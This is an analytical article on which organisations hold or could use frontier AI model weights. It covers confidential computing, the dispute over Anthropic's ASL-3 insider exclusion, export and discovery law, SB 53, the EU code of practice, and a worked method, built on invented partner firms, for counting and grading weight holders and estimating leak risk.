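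The promises don't cover the weights before they reach that memory. An iPhone can refuse to send a prompt to an unapproved machine, but it has no control over a weights file already in Google's data centre. Protecting that file requires encryption and a key service that gives the decryption key only to approved machines. Apple hasn't said whether it protects the model this way. If it stored the weights unencrypted on Google's disks, Google could copy them without Apple breaking any promise to its users. Apple probably does encrypt them, given how carefully it designed the rest of the system, but that is a guess.

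It is also unclear whether Apple wants to hide AFM Cloud Pro from Google. NVIDIA describes the models as custom-built by Apple and Google, and Apple's agreement with Google gives it some right to draw on Gemini. Google may already have a copy of the weights, or of something close to them, from the development work. Google has physical custody of the weights because it runs the model, but Apple's announcement doesn't establish whether Google can decrypt them.

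### What can still go wrong

Confidential computing depends on complicated hardware, which has flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list possible faults in the processors, the hypervisor and the AI chips, any of which might let a host read isolated memory. Someone could also tamper with a component before it reaches the data centre. A developer can patch known flaws, and RAND's strictest level calls for a team that looks for unknown ones. Theft of the attestation signing keys would be worse, because a thief could present an ordinary machine as a protected one and request the decryption key.

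A compromised key holder can defeat the system even if Brandt's hardware works perfectly and none of its staff are involved. Someone who takes over a Tamarind key administrator's account can add their own machine to the approved list. That machine will then pass the key service's checks and receive the key. Requiring two people to approve changes to the list reduces this risk, as it does with ordinary key rules.

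The most awkward limit is physical access, which a host always has. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some of the protections in Intel's and AMD's processors. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

That reply is consistent with how the industry defines the technology. The Confidential Computing Consortium, quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims to ensure that reading protected data is "not an economically or logically viable attack". This may be enough for a hospital's records or a bank's transactions, but frontier weights are so valuable that a thief could spend a great deal on stealing them and still profit. RAND therefore recommends, at its top two levels, isolated environments that also resist physical attacks.

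Confidential computing can stop a curious administrator from reading the weights remotely. It forces a determined host to tamper with its own machines, which takes skill and is more likely to leave evidence. Because such tampering remains possible, a developer still needs guards, cameras and a trustworthy host. The technology also doesn't protect copies of the weights kept outside the encrypted environment.

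### Whether developers protect their weights this way everywhere

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it protects its weights with confidential computing at every host. The published statements are all narrower, though a developer may be doing this without announcing it.

Anthropic has published the most on the subject, but in 2025 it was still building its system and relying on its providers for part of the security. Its choice of chips makes this harder. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 noted that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing. Google's chips may support it now.

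Google comes closest, for one product. IT-Online reported that companies would be able to run Gemini on their own premises on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, with confidential computing securing "sensitive code in the Gemini models" from unauthorised access. The phrase presumably includes the weights, since a customer with physical custody of Gemini could otherwise copy them. The claim applies only to these on-premises installations.

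The developer Cohere sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which it advertises mainly as protection for its customers. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the service as designed to keep prompts and responses secret from the operator of the machines. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a product for "frontier model builders" that would protect models across many companies' data centres, but it names no developer that has adopted the product. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this type by mid-2027.

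Even universal adoption of confidential computing wouldn't exclude every partner, because it keeps out only those who control neither the keys nor the list of approved programs. Amazon itself operates Claude on Bedrock. If every Bedrock server used confidential computing but Amazon still held the keys, Amazon could run the model exactly as before.

Encryption and attestation could make a bigger difference at Colossus, where SpaceX owns the machines. If Anthropic uses these protections there and controls the keys, even a SpaceX administrator who manages the servers' software would probably have to physically tamper with a machine to get Claude's weights. Neither company appears to have said whether Anthropic does this.

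## How security policies and laws classify partners and their staff

A host's technicians don't work for the developer, but some of them can touch machines that have the developer's weights in memory. A security policy can classify them as outsiders, as it would a burglar, or as insiders, as it would the developer's own engineers. This choice was the central issue in a November 2025 public argument about whether Anthropic was keeping one of its safety commitments.

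### The charge against Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In 2025 the policy included a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models that might substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promised that such models would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. The promise did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources and skills.

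Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the company was breaking this promise. His argument has four premises.

1. Corporate espionage teams are on Anthropic's list, and the list has no exception for teams at Google, Microsoft or Amazon.
2. Ordinary data centres belonging to those three companies hold Claude's weights. Habryka inferred this from the regions in which they sell Claude.
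3. A senior executive at one of the companies could get a team to the machines. The team could alter the access logs or redirect a new server's traffic, and Anthropic probably has no cameras or tamper-proof logs of its own that would reveal this.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a running server. Habryka pointed to the paper on confidential inference that Anthropic had co-written, and thought that most data centres lacked the protections it recommends.

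If all four are true, Anthropic is not highly protected against a group on its own list.

The second premise was weakest for Microsoft. Region lists are imperfect evidence of copies, and Habryka added Microsoft on the day it announced that it would sell Claude, when those models still ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. But one host is enough for the argument, and Amazon operates Claude on Bedrock.

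Anthropic could have answered the first premise by saying that Google and Amazon are among the ten or so groups it excludes. Habryka responded that someone who already controls the building doesn't need the novel hacking techniques that define those groups. He also doubted that a list broad enough to include Amazon and Google would stop at about ten.

Habryka did not expect a theft. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. These were guesses, and he compared such a theft to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A low chance of an attempt doesn't answer his charge, because Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams whether or not they were likely to try. Habryka didn't think Anthropic had been especially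 reckless, but he wanted the wording of its policy to be taken seriously.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to everywhere it deploys its models, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered by referring him to a change Anthropic had made to the policy on 14 May 2025.

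Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the same change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft given AI's current capabilities.

Anthropic (2026) describes the May 2025 change as a minor revision to a footnote. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded from the threats ASL-3 covered were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision excluded all "sophisticated insiders", whom the policy defined as those who had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. Insiders without such access were "basic", and Anthropic still promised robust controls against them. The change came about a week before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model.

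The policy left unclear whether "insider" in this exclusion covered a host's staff as well as Anthropic's, and whether "access to systems" meant being able to reach the machines or having permission to use the weights on them. The table shows what each combination of readings implies for an Amazon executive who can get a team into the server room but has no permission to use Claude's weights.

| Who is an insider | What "access" means | How the policy treats the executive |
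|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's people only | Either | As an outsider, so the promise of protection applies |
| Host staff too | Getting at the machines | As a sophisticated insider, so the promise doesn't apply |
| Host staff too | Permission to use the weights | As a basic insider, so Anthropic still owes robust controls |

The exclusion counters Habryka's argument only in the case described in the second row. Karnofsky's first reply fits that case, but his later comments don't. When Habryka pressed him, Karnofsky said he had associated sophisticated insiders with "actually having authorized access to model weights". He added that he had asked around and still wasn't sure why the policy used different wording.

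That interpretation puts most of a host's staff back in scope. Karnofsky accepted this, and said he thought of partners' employees who had physical access but no authorised access as attackers Anthropic had to withstand. His impression was that Anthropic could withstand them, though he hadn't followed all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security. The disagreement had moved from what the policy meant to how strong the hosts' defences were, which outsiders can't check.

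#### How many people the exclusion covers

Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people counted as sophisticated insiders under Karnofsky's original definition. He said that he and the people he had asked had expected the number to be 50 to 100 when they read the policy. He didn't explain how he arrived at either figure.

Karnofsky gave no number, but he thought that Anthropic's own staff outnumbered the outsiders who met the definition, and that partners did not have thousands of people with authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that authorisation was irrelevant, because a security policy exists to stop people from doing what nobody has authorised. This is right about theft, but authorisation still matters in practice, because a technician without it has to defeat controls on the machine that an authorised person can already pass.

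#### What "insider" normally means

Karnofsky supported his broad interpretation with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's definition of an insider. It covers anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, including contractors and repair staff. However, an Amazon technician gets that authorisation from Amazon, for Amazon's machines, so the definition clearly makes the technician an insider at Amazon but not necessarily at Anthropic.

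Another commenter searched RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which had influenced policies like Anthropic's, and found that it almost always discussed insiders as employees. One sentence gave "company employees" only as an example, so the term could include other people.

Anthropic's own explanation of the May 2025 change is better evidence. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic justifies the exclusion partly by "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" and does not mention partners' staff. If Anthropic had meant to exclude everyone at Amazon, Google and Microsoft who could access the machines, it would have needed a different justification, because it doesn't employ those people or control how many there are.

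On the wording alone, Habryka's argument that a host's staff were not insiders was the stronger one. But it doesn't establish that Anthropic broke its promise, because his fourth premise was that a host's team could extract the weights without much difficulty. Whether they could depends on the protections in place at each site, which Anthropic has not published.

### What the policy provides now

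Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, doesn't define "insider".

Anthropic now commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to report changes in them, which is a different promise from the one Habryka examined. In 2025 a critic could argue that Anthropic had failed because a particular attacker could steal the weights, but under the current text the critic would have to argue that the protections had weakened.

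The details have moved to the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In the first, published in February 2026, Anthropic said it aimed to protect weights against corporate espionage. Three months after the dispute, Anthropic had kept both passages that caused it, the one excluding sophisticated insiders and the one defining them by their access to systems that process weights.

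According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report, published in August, has the same exclusions, and Anthropic acknowledges that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Anthropic also expects the problem to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity.

Both reports list ten security controls, most of which concern Anthropic's own staff and systems. For example, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights, and only Anthropic-managed devices can log in to systems that contain them. These rules can't protect the copies on Bedrock, which Amazon runs. Amazon must have its own controls, which Anthropic's list doesn't describe. Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, as ai.rud.is noted, and didn't identify which six.

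For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading states. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy committed Anthropic to this level unilaterally, while the new one only recommends it. They add that Anthropic didn't lower any protections already in place.

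One of the recommendations would reclassify hosts. Anthropic suggests that if a credible regime enforced safety rules across the industry, companies bound by it would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, but under one, Google and SpaceX, which both develop competing models, could host Claude without Anthropic having to defend against the companies themselves. Anthropic would still need to defend against their dishonest employees.

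### RAND's advice and what came after it

Much of this vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 report. Two of its main recommendations were to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, and to reduce the number of people authorised to use them. Both recommendations made sense for a developer that ran its models in a few data centres.

The first is now hard to follow for a developer that serves its models from several companies' data centres. The second is easier, because servers load the weights automatically and few people need authorisation. However, it limits only authorised access, not the number of people at a host who can open a server cabinet.

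Later standards either hold the developer responsible for the host or treat the host as a possible attacker. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy took the first approach, requiring the company to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This gives the developer a reason to negotiate for better security, but the developer may be unable to check the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design for confidential inference takes the second approach and gives the host only encrypted weights, so it matters less whether a technician counts as an insider.

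### Export rules and encrypted weights

American export law distinguishes more explicitly than any of these policies between storing weights and being able to use them. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, sending software or technology abroad usually counts as an export, just as sending goods does. But sending, taking or storing software or technology is not an export if it meets the four conditions in section 734.18 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

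- It is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption, which means that it stays encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The sender and the recipient can be the same person.
- The encryption meets the American government's standard for cryptographic modules, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

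Someone who can get at the encrypted file but can't decrypt it has not received the technology.

Section 734.19 covers "access information", such as decryption keys, passwords and network access codes. If sending someone the plaintext would require a licence, giving that person the key requires a comparable authorisation when the sender knows that the key will release the technology without the authorisation it needs.

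Suppose that Brandt, the firm that stores Tamarind's encrypted backup, keeps its drives in Ireland, and that American law requires a licence to send Tamarind's weights there. There are three cases.

In the first case, Brandt only stores the file, and Tamarind keeps the key in the United States. If the other conditions hold, Tamarind hasn't exported anything, even though a complete copy of the weights is in Dublin.

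In the second case, Tamarind emails Brandt the key. Brandt is now a third party with the means of decryption, so the encryption no longer counts as end-to-end. Tamarind also needs the same authorisation to send the key as it would to send the weights in plaintext, even though the email might be only a few hundred bytes long and the terabyte of encrypted weights stays in Dublin.

The third case is the usual one for AI services. Tamarind rents servers from Brandt, keeps control of the key and decrypts the weights on the servers to run the model. Brandt's staff never receive the key, but plaintext weights are now in Ireland, on machines Brandt owns. The exclusion covers sending, taking and storing encrypted material, but does not mention computing with it after decryption. Tamarind's lawyers could argue that the rented servers are within Tamarind's own security boundary, and that Tamarind has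 only sent the weights to itself. A cautious developer would still treat this as an export and get a licence.

Whether Tamarind has also released the weights to Brandt's staff is a separate question. Under the regulations, a release generally happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology, or learns it from someone else. Tamarind has probably not released the weights to a technician who could read the memory but doesn't. Confidential computing would strengthen the argument that there was no release, but the unencrypted weights would still be in Ireland.

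Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so a host in Texas would have to consider its engineers' citizenship as well as the location of its servers.

The exclusion in section 734.18 therefore exempts physical custody of an encrypted copy, while the rule on access information governs operational access. Neither rule applies to a legal right alone. If Tamarind signed a contract promising a copy to a foreign investor, it would normally export nothing until it sent the copy or a key.

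#### Whether weights need a licence

These rules affect AI companies only if sending weights abroad requires a licence, which looked likely for a few months in 2025. In January of that year, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that added model weights to the list of controlled technologies for the first time. The rule covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models less capable than the best published ones.

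Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Removing the rule's text requires a formal notice, not just an announcement. No replacement aimed specifically at weights appears to have taken effect since then.

Without an export control on model weights, an American developer can generally send its weights, encrypted or not, to a host in Ireland without a licence. It still has to comply with embargoes, lists of barred companies and bans on supporting certain weapons programmes. If the government reintroduced such a control, the location of the encryption keys could determine which foreign hosts required a licence.

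### "Possession, custody, or control"

American lawyers often use the phrase "possession, custody, or control". It resembles the distinction between custody, access and legal right, but it draws the lines differently and serves another purpose. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one side in a lawsuit can require the other to produce documents and data in its possession, custody or control. The CLOUD Act of 2018 uses the same words for data that American communications and cloud companies hold for their customers, even on servers abroad.

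Any one of the three is enough. Possession and custody both roughly match physical custody, which includes holding an encrypted copy. A court could order Brandt to hand over its backup even though Brandt couldn't decrypt it.

"Control" is harder to match because courts disagree about it. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company controls documents only if it has a legal right to obtain them on demand, and so refused to make an American accounting firm produce papers held by its Swiss affiliate. In *Shcherbakovskiy v. Da Capo Al Fine* (2007), the appeals court in New York considered access and the practical ability to obtain documents sufficient.

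Under the legal-right test, a company can control weights it has never received. Microsoft might control an OpenAI model if its contract lets it demand a copy, though it's unclear from the published terms whether it can. Under the practical test, a contractor with no legal rights to a model might control it because its engineers can log in and copy it. A court's finding that a company controls some weights is therefore poor evidence that the company stores or can run them.

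### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A host that runs someone else's model has no duties under the Act for that model.

The larger developers must describe in a published framework how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. A host's staff are either internal or external parties, so a developer can't leave them out by disputing who counts as an "insider". The Act requires developers to describe their practices but doesn't set a minimum standard for them. It also doesn't define "unreleased". The word presumably covers the weights of a model that customers can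 use only by sending prompts, since the developer has released access to the model but not the weights.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law. Anthropic said its compliance framework covers the protection of model weights. The framework is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a change to one doesn't automatically change the other.

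Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill listed unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and their modification or exfiltration, as one type of incident. Under the Act as passed, such an event qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose complete frontier model weights were stolen would therefore have no duty to report the theft under this provision unless it had led to death or injury.

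Exfiltration and transfer concern physical custody, while unauthorised access is closer to operational access. A legal right matters only because it helps determine what is authorised. The provision does not cover query access. In April 2026, for example, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to its model interface, which gave them access to the restricted Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, they could send the model prompts but did not reach its weights.

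### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is far more specific about weights. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures apply to the most capable models, which the drafters expected to pose society-wide risks. A developer must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, which makes the meaning of "unreleased" much clearer than in California.

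Signatories agree to keep an internal register of every device and location where they store weights. The register is a direct record of physical custody, and a complete one would include the hosts' data centres. If regulators could see the registers, they could count a developer's hosts without relying on press releases.

The code's other measures concern operational access. Developers should keep the weights encrypted in storage and transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into memory that doesn't retain them. They should also use confidential computing where appropriate, explicitly authorise each person and program that can access the weights, and review those permissions at least every six months. Developers can use different measures if those achieve the same goals.

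The code covers insiders more broadly than Anthropic's policy did, including some who have no permission to use the weights. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have access to the weights or "might reasonably obtain" it, and on those who could get into the systems that manage access. It is debatable whether a cloud company's technician counts as one of the developer's contractors, but the code separately limits physical access to data centres to people who need it.

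A signatory must send regulators a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it. Unlike in California, this deadline doesn't depend on whether the theft has injured anyone.

### The same partners under each rule

These rules apply very differently to Tamarind's three partners. Ashby, which has no copy yet, is affected mainly by the rule for lawsuits, because the others are about protecting or moving copies. The table's entries for the export rules are based on the assumption that the partner is abroad and that Tamarind needs a licence to send it the weights.

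| Rule | Ashby: entitled to a copy, none delivered | Brandt: encrypted backup, no key | Corso: working login, no right to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 exclusion, if "access" means getting at the systems | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, because a backup drive doesn't process weights | Applies if contractors are insiders |
| Export rules | No export before delivery | No export if the encryption meets the conditions | Giving Corso the login may need authorisation |
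| Possession, custody, or control | Control, under the legal-right test | Possession | Possibly control, under the practical test |
| SB 53 incident report | Nothing to report | Theft of the file, only after death or injury | Unauthorised use, only after death or injury |
| European code | Outside the security measures | The drive belongs on the register | The six-monthly review should find the login |

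## How to count the organisations that hold usable weights

Outsiders have no official list of the organisations that hold a frontier model's weights. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made developers report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" of certain powerful models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). Even full answers would have left gaps, because a licensee such as Ashby doesn't own the model, and Corso, the contractor with a forgotten login, neither owns nor possesses it. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a government register that would collect each model's size, training compute and security standards, among other things, but the paper's summary doesn't mention collecting the names of those who hold copies.

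No published method for counting holders appears to exist, so the one below is new. Others could reasonably choose different rules, but they would need to settle them before counting, or two people with the same evidence will get different totals.

### What counts as one organisation

A count applies to one named model, because a host may have one model from a family such as Claude or Gemini and not another. A fine-tuned version counts as the same model because it keeps most of the original's abilities, but a distilled model counts as a different one.

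A count is also accurate only for a particular date. In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute its proprietary, unreleased weights outside OpenAI and Microsoft, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Less than two years later, Los Alamos National Laboratory was running o3, so a 2025 count can't rely on OpenAI's statement, even if it was accurate at the time.

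Counting the organisations that hold a model's weights is of little use once the developer has published them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of model weights, records that Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It was possible to count the outside holders between those dates, but after publication anyone could download a copy.

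The remaining rules decide which bodies count separately.

- A parent company and the subsidiaries it controls count as one organisation. SpaceX and xAI therefore count once, but a minority investor counts separately from the company it invests in.
- A subcontractor counts separately if its own managers direct the staff who can reach the machines or the keys. Temporary workers who take orders from the host count as the host's staff.
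- A government body and the contractor that runs its site count once if they look after the same machine under one chain of command. Two agencies that each run their own machine count as two.
- A landlord counts only if its staff routinely handle the servers.
- The developer doesn't count, because the aim is to find out how many outsiders hold the weights. Anyone who wants the number of all holders can add one.

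### Three sets and their overlaps

For a given model and date, let R be the set of organisations with a legal right to the weights, C the set with physical custody of a copy, and O the set with operational access. An organisation can be in one, two or all three.

Suppose Tamarind has a model called Linden and seven partners. Ashby, Brandt and Corso are in their usual positions. Denholm is a cloud company that sells Linden to its own customers and runs it for them. Elstow owns and maintains servers that Tamarind rents, and Tamarind runs Linden on them without confidential computing. Farrow is a research institute whose contract lets its scientists run Linden with their own code in Tamarind's data centre. Garnet had a licence, now expired, and received a copy with the key. It never deleted the files and could still start the model on its own servers.

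| Partner | R: legal right | C: physical custody | O: operational access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Yes | No | No |
| Brandt | No | Yes | No |
| Corso | No | No | Yes |
| Denholm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elstow | No | Yes | No |
| Farrow | Yes | No | Yes |
| Garnet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 4 |

There are seven partners, but the three totals add up to 11 because some partners are in more than one set. The inclusion–exclusion formula corrects for this. In the formula, vertical bars mean "the number of organisations in", ∪ means "in at least one of" and ∩ means "in all of".

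|R ∪ C ∪ O| = |R| + |C| + |O| − |R ∩ C| − |R ∩ O| − |C ∩ O| + |R ∩ C ∩ O|

Denholm is the only partner in both R and C. Denholm and Farrow are in both R and O, and Denholm and Garnet are in both C and O. Only Denholm is in all three. The calculation is therefore:

3 + 4 + 4 − 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 7

Adding up the totals counts Denholm three times. Subtracting the three overlaps removes it three times, which leaves it out of the count, so the final term adds it back.

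With seven partners in a table, counting the rows is easier than using the formula. The formula is useful when only totals are available, for example if a regulator published the sizes of the sets and their overlaps without naming the members. Without the overlaps, the totals of 3, 4 and 4 would fit any number of holders from 4 to 11.

Seven is still a poor count of the outsiders that have Linden, because it includes Ashby, which has no copy, and Brandt, which can't read its copy.

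### Strict and loose usability

Under a strict definition, an organisation holds usable weights if it has them in plaintext or can decrypt them without anyone else's permission, and also controls the architecture, tokenizer, inference code and enough processors to run them. Rented processors count if the organisation could move the weights to another supplier's machines.

An organisation that has everything else it needs to run a model may still lack the processors. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, notes that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more AI processors for running Kimi K3, and concludes that possessing the weights is necessary but not sufficient. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* observes that what a small hospital can run depends on its memory, its processors and the work of fitting the model into its systems. The paper proposes recording when particular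 users can deploy a model separately from when its weights become available. A count of strict holders should also record the two dates separately, since a partner might receive the files in March and not have enough processors until June.

Only Denholm and Garnet hold Linden in the strict sense. Garnet counts even though it has no right to run the model, because the definition concerns what it can do. Corso and Farrow can run Linden today on Tamarind's machines, but Tamarind can stop them by cancelling their accounts.

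Under a loose definition, an organisation also counts if it could obtain usable weights by breaching a contract or getting around a protection. This definition needs a limit, because sufficiently skilled hackers could break into almost any system, and the count would then include many intelligence agencies. A sensible limit is to include only organisations that could obtain the weights with their existing access, staff and buildings.

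The loose definition adds three partners. Elstow could read the weights from the memory of its own servers. Farrow's scientists and Corso's engineers can run their own code on the weights, so they could probably copy them out. All three could then rent processors to run them. The definition still excludes Brandt because it would have to steal the key from Tamarind, and storing the backup doesn't make that easier. It also excludes Ashby because its servers hold no copy to unlock. Ashby may well receive a copy next month, but it would do so by enforcing its contract.

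Linden therefore has two strict holders, five loose holders and seven partners with some kind of hold on the weights. A newspaper could accurately report any of these numbers if it explained what the number counted.

In this example, the strict holders are the partners in both C and O, but this is not always true. If Denholm could run Linden only as a sealed system, without access to the plaintext, it would still be in both sets, but it would count as a loose holder because it could try to break the seal.

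The loose count does not distinguish easy thefts from difficult ones. If Tamarind turned on confidential computing at Elstow, Elstow's staff would have to tamper with the hardware to get the weights, which is much harder than reading ordinary memory. Elstow would remain in the count because it would still have the machines, so the added security has to appear in an estimate of risk instead.

### Grading the evidence

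Outsiders rarely have a table like the one for Linden, so they have to build one from public evidence. Five kinds of evidence are common, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Grade | What it is best at showing | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or regulatory filing | Legal rights | May not reveal whether the developer delivered a copy |
| Technical documentation | Custody and operational access | Often describes a whole service and not one model |
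| Company statement | Whatever the company specifically confirms | Vague words such as "access" or "operates" |
| Press report | Deals that the companies haven't announced | Unnamed sources and repeated retellings |
| Inference | Likely arrangements that nobody has described | Depends on an assumption that may be false |

The order is only a guide, because the same document can be strong evidence for one set and weak evidence for another. Microsoft's published agreement with OpenAI is strong evidence that Microsoft belongs in R, but it doesn't show which models' weights are on Microsoft's disks. Anyone counting therefore has to grade each document separately for R, C and O.

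Ten articles that repeat one newspaper's story count as one piece of evidence. For example, most of the reports about Apple's access to Gemini trace back to one person who spoke to The Information.

A conclusion that follows directly from a document gets the same grade as the document. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory had a copy of o3, because its isolated supercomputer was running the model. The laboratory's announcement counts as a company statement, although the laboratory is a government body. The conclusion that SpaceX has Claude's weights is an inference, because it also requires an assumption about what Anthropic does with the machines it rents.

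Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that large cloud companies may use up to about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If so, these companies are running a great deal of inference on other firms' models. But the estimate covers the group as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a particular company belongs in C or O for a particular model.

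### Confirmed and upper counts

The confirmed count for a set is the number of organisations that good evidence places in it. Good evidence means at least one item from the top three grades that covers the named model and the date. If the evidence is older than the date, there should also be some sign that the arrangement has continued.

The upper count adds every organisation that might hold usable weights, given the evidence. Each addition needs a specific reason, such as a credible press report, a contract that would normally involve a copy, or an old delivery with no sign of deletion. Being a large company that owns data centres isn't enough.

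Suppose a journalist investigates Linden. A stock market filing describes Ashby's licence. Denholm's technical manual says that Denholm runs Linden under licence on its own machines. Farrow has announced that its scientists run the model with their own code in Tamarind's data centre. Another filing mentions that Tamarind rents servers from Elstow, but not what Tamarind uses them for. Two years ago Garnet announced that it had received Linden and could run it on its own servers, but its licence has since ended. Nothing public connects Tamarind with Brandt or Corso.

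| What the journalist counts | Confirmed count | Upper count | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: legal right | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: physical custody | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| O: operational access | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| In at least one set | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Strictly usable weights | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Loosely usable weights | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The true number is higher than the upper count in four of the six rows. The journalist made no mistake, but an upper count covers only the candidates somebody has found. Nobody outside Tamarind knows about Brandt, and nobody, including Tamarind, knows about Corso's login. The name "upper count" is therefore slightly misleading, and it is safer to read it as the highest number the known evidence supports.

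#### Why silence isn't evidence of absence

Brandt's backup is secret for ordinary reasons. Companies don't usually publish storage contracts, and a developer has a good security reason not to reveal where its copies are. Military customers may be legally unable to discuss their copies.

The Commerce Department may know of organisations holding usable weights that no public document mentions. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that, before proposing its 2024 reporting rule, the department had collected responses to a similar mandatory survey from major AI developers and computing providers. That information may be out of date, because President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the survey in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order on similar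 matters as expanding voluntary oversight without formal licensing.

How much silence should change an estimate depends on how likely a real holder would be to leave a public trace. Suppose the journalist thinks there is a 30 percent chance that some other partner has a copy of Linden, and that only 20 percent of such arrangements ever become public. Finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 26 percent:

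(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) = 0.255

If 90 percent of such arrangements became public, the same silence would lower the estimate to about 4 percent. These percentages are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. A cloud company that sells a model to the public has to advertise it, so silence is evidence that no such arrangement exists, whereas a company that stores an encrypted backup has no reason to mention it.

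A specific denial is better evidence than silence. In 2023, OpenAI said that it distributed certain weights to nobody except Microsoft. That statement would have justified removing other candidates from an upper count for those models at that time.

### From a count to a risk

The number of holders matters mainly because any one of them could lose control of the weights, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting sites can remove a posted file, which stops many casual users, but determined users can still find copies saved or posted elsewhere. The most useful measure of risk is therefore the chance that at least one holder loses control of the weights.

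Let p be the chance that a particular holder loses usable weights within a year. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. If the holders' chances are independent, meaning that a loss at one makes a loss at another neither more nor less likely, then the chance that none of them loses the weights is the product of these figures. The rest is the chance of at least one loss:

chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

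The chances in this table are invented. RAND counted only one or two leaks of leading models, far too few to estimate a leak rate for each kind of host.

| Holders | Calculation | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 1% | 1 − 0.99² | 1.99% |
| Eight at 1% | 1 − 0.99⁸ | 7.73% |
| Two at 1% and one at 5% | 1 − 0.99² × 0.95 | 6.89% |

Adding one careless partner to the original two raises the risk by 4.9 percentage points, and adding six careful ones raises it by 5.7. A developer choosing between one cheap host with weak security and several with good security might therefore face about the same risk either way, but couldn't tell this from the number of holders alone.

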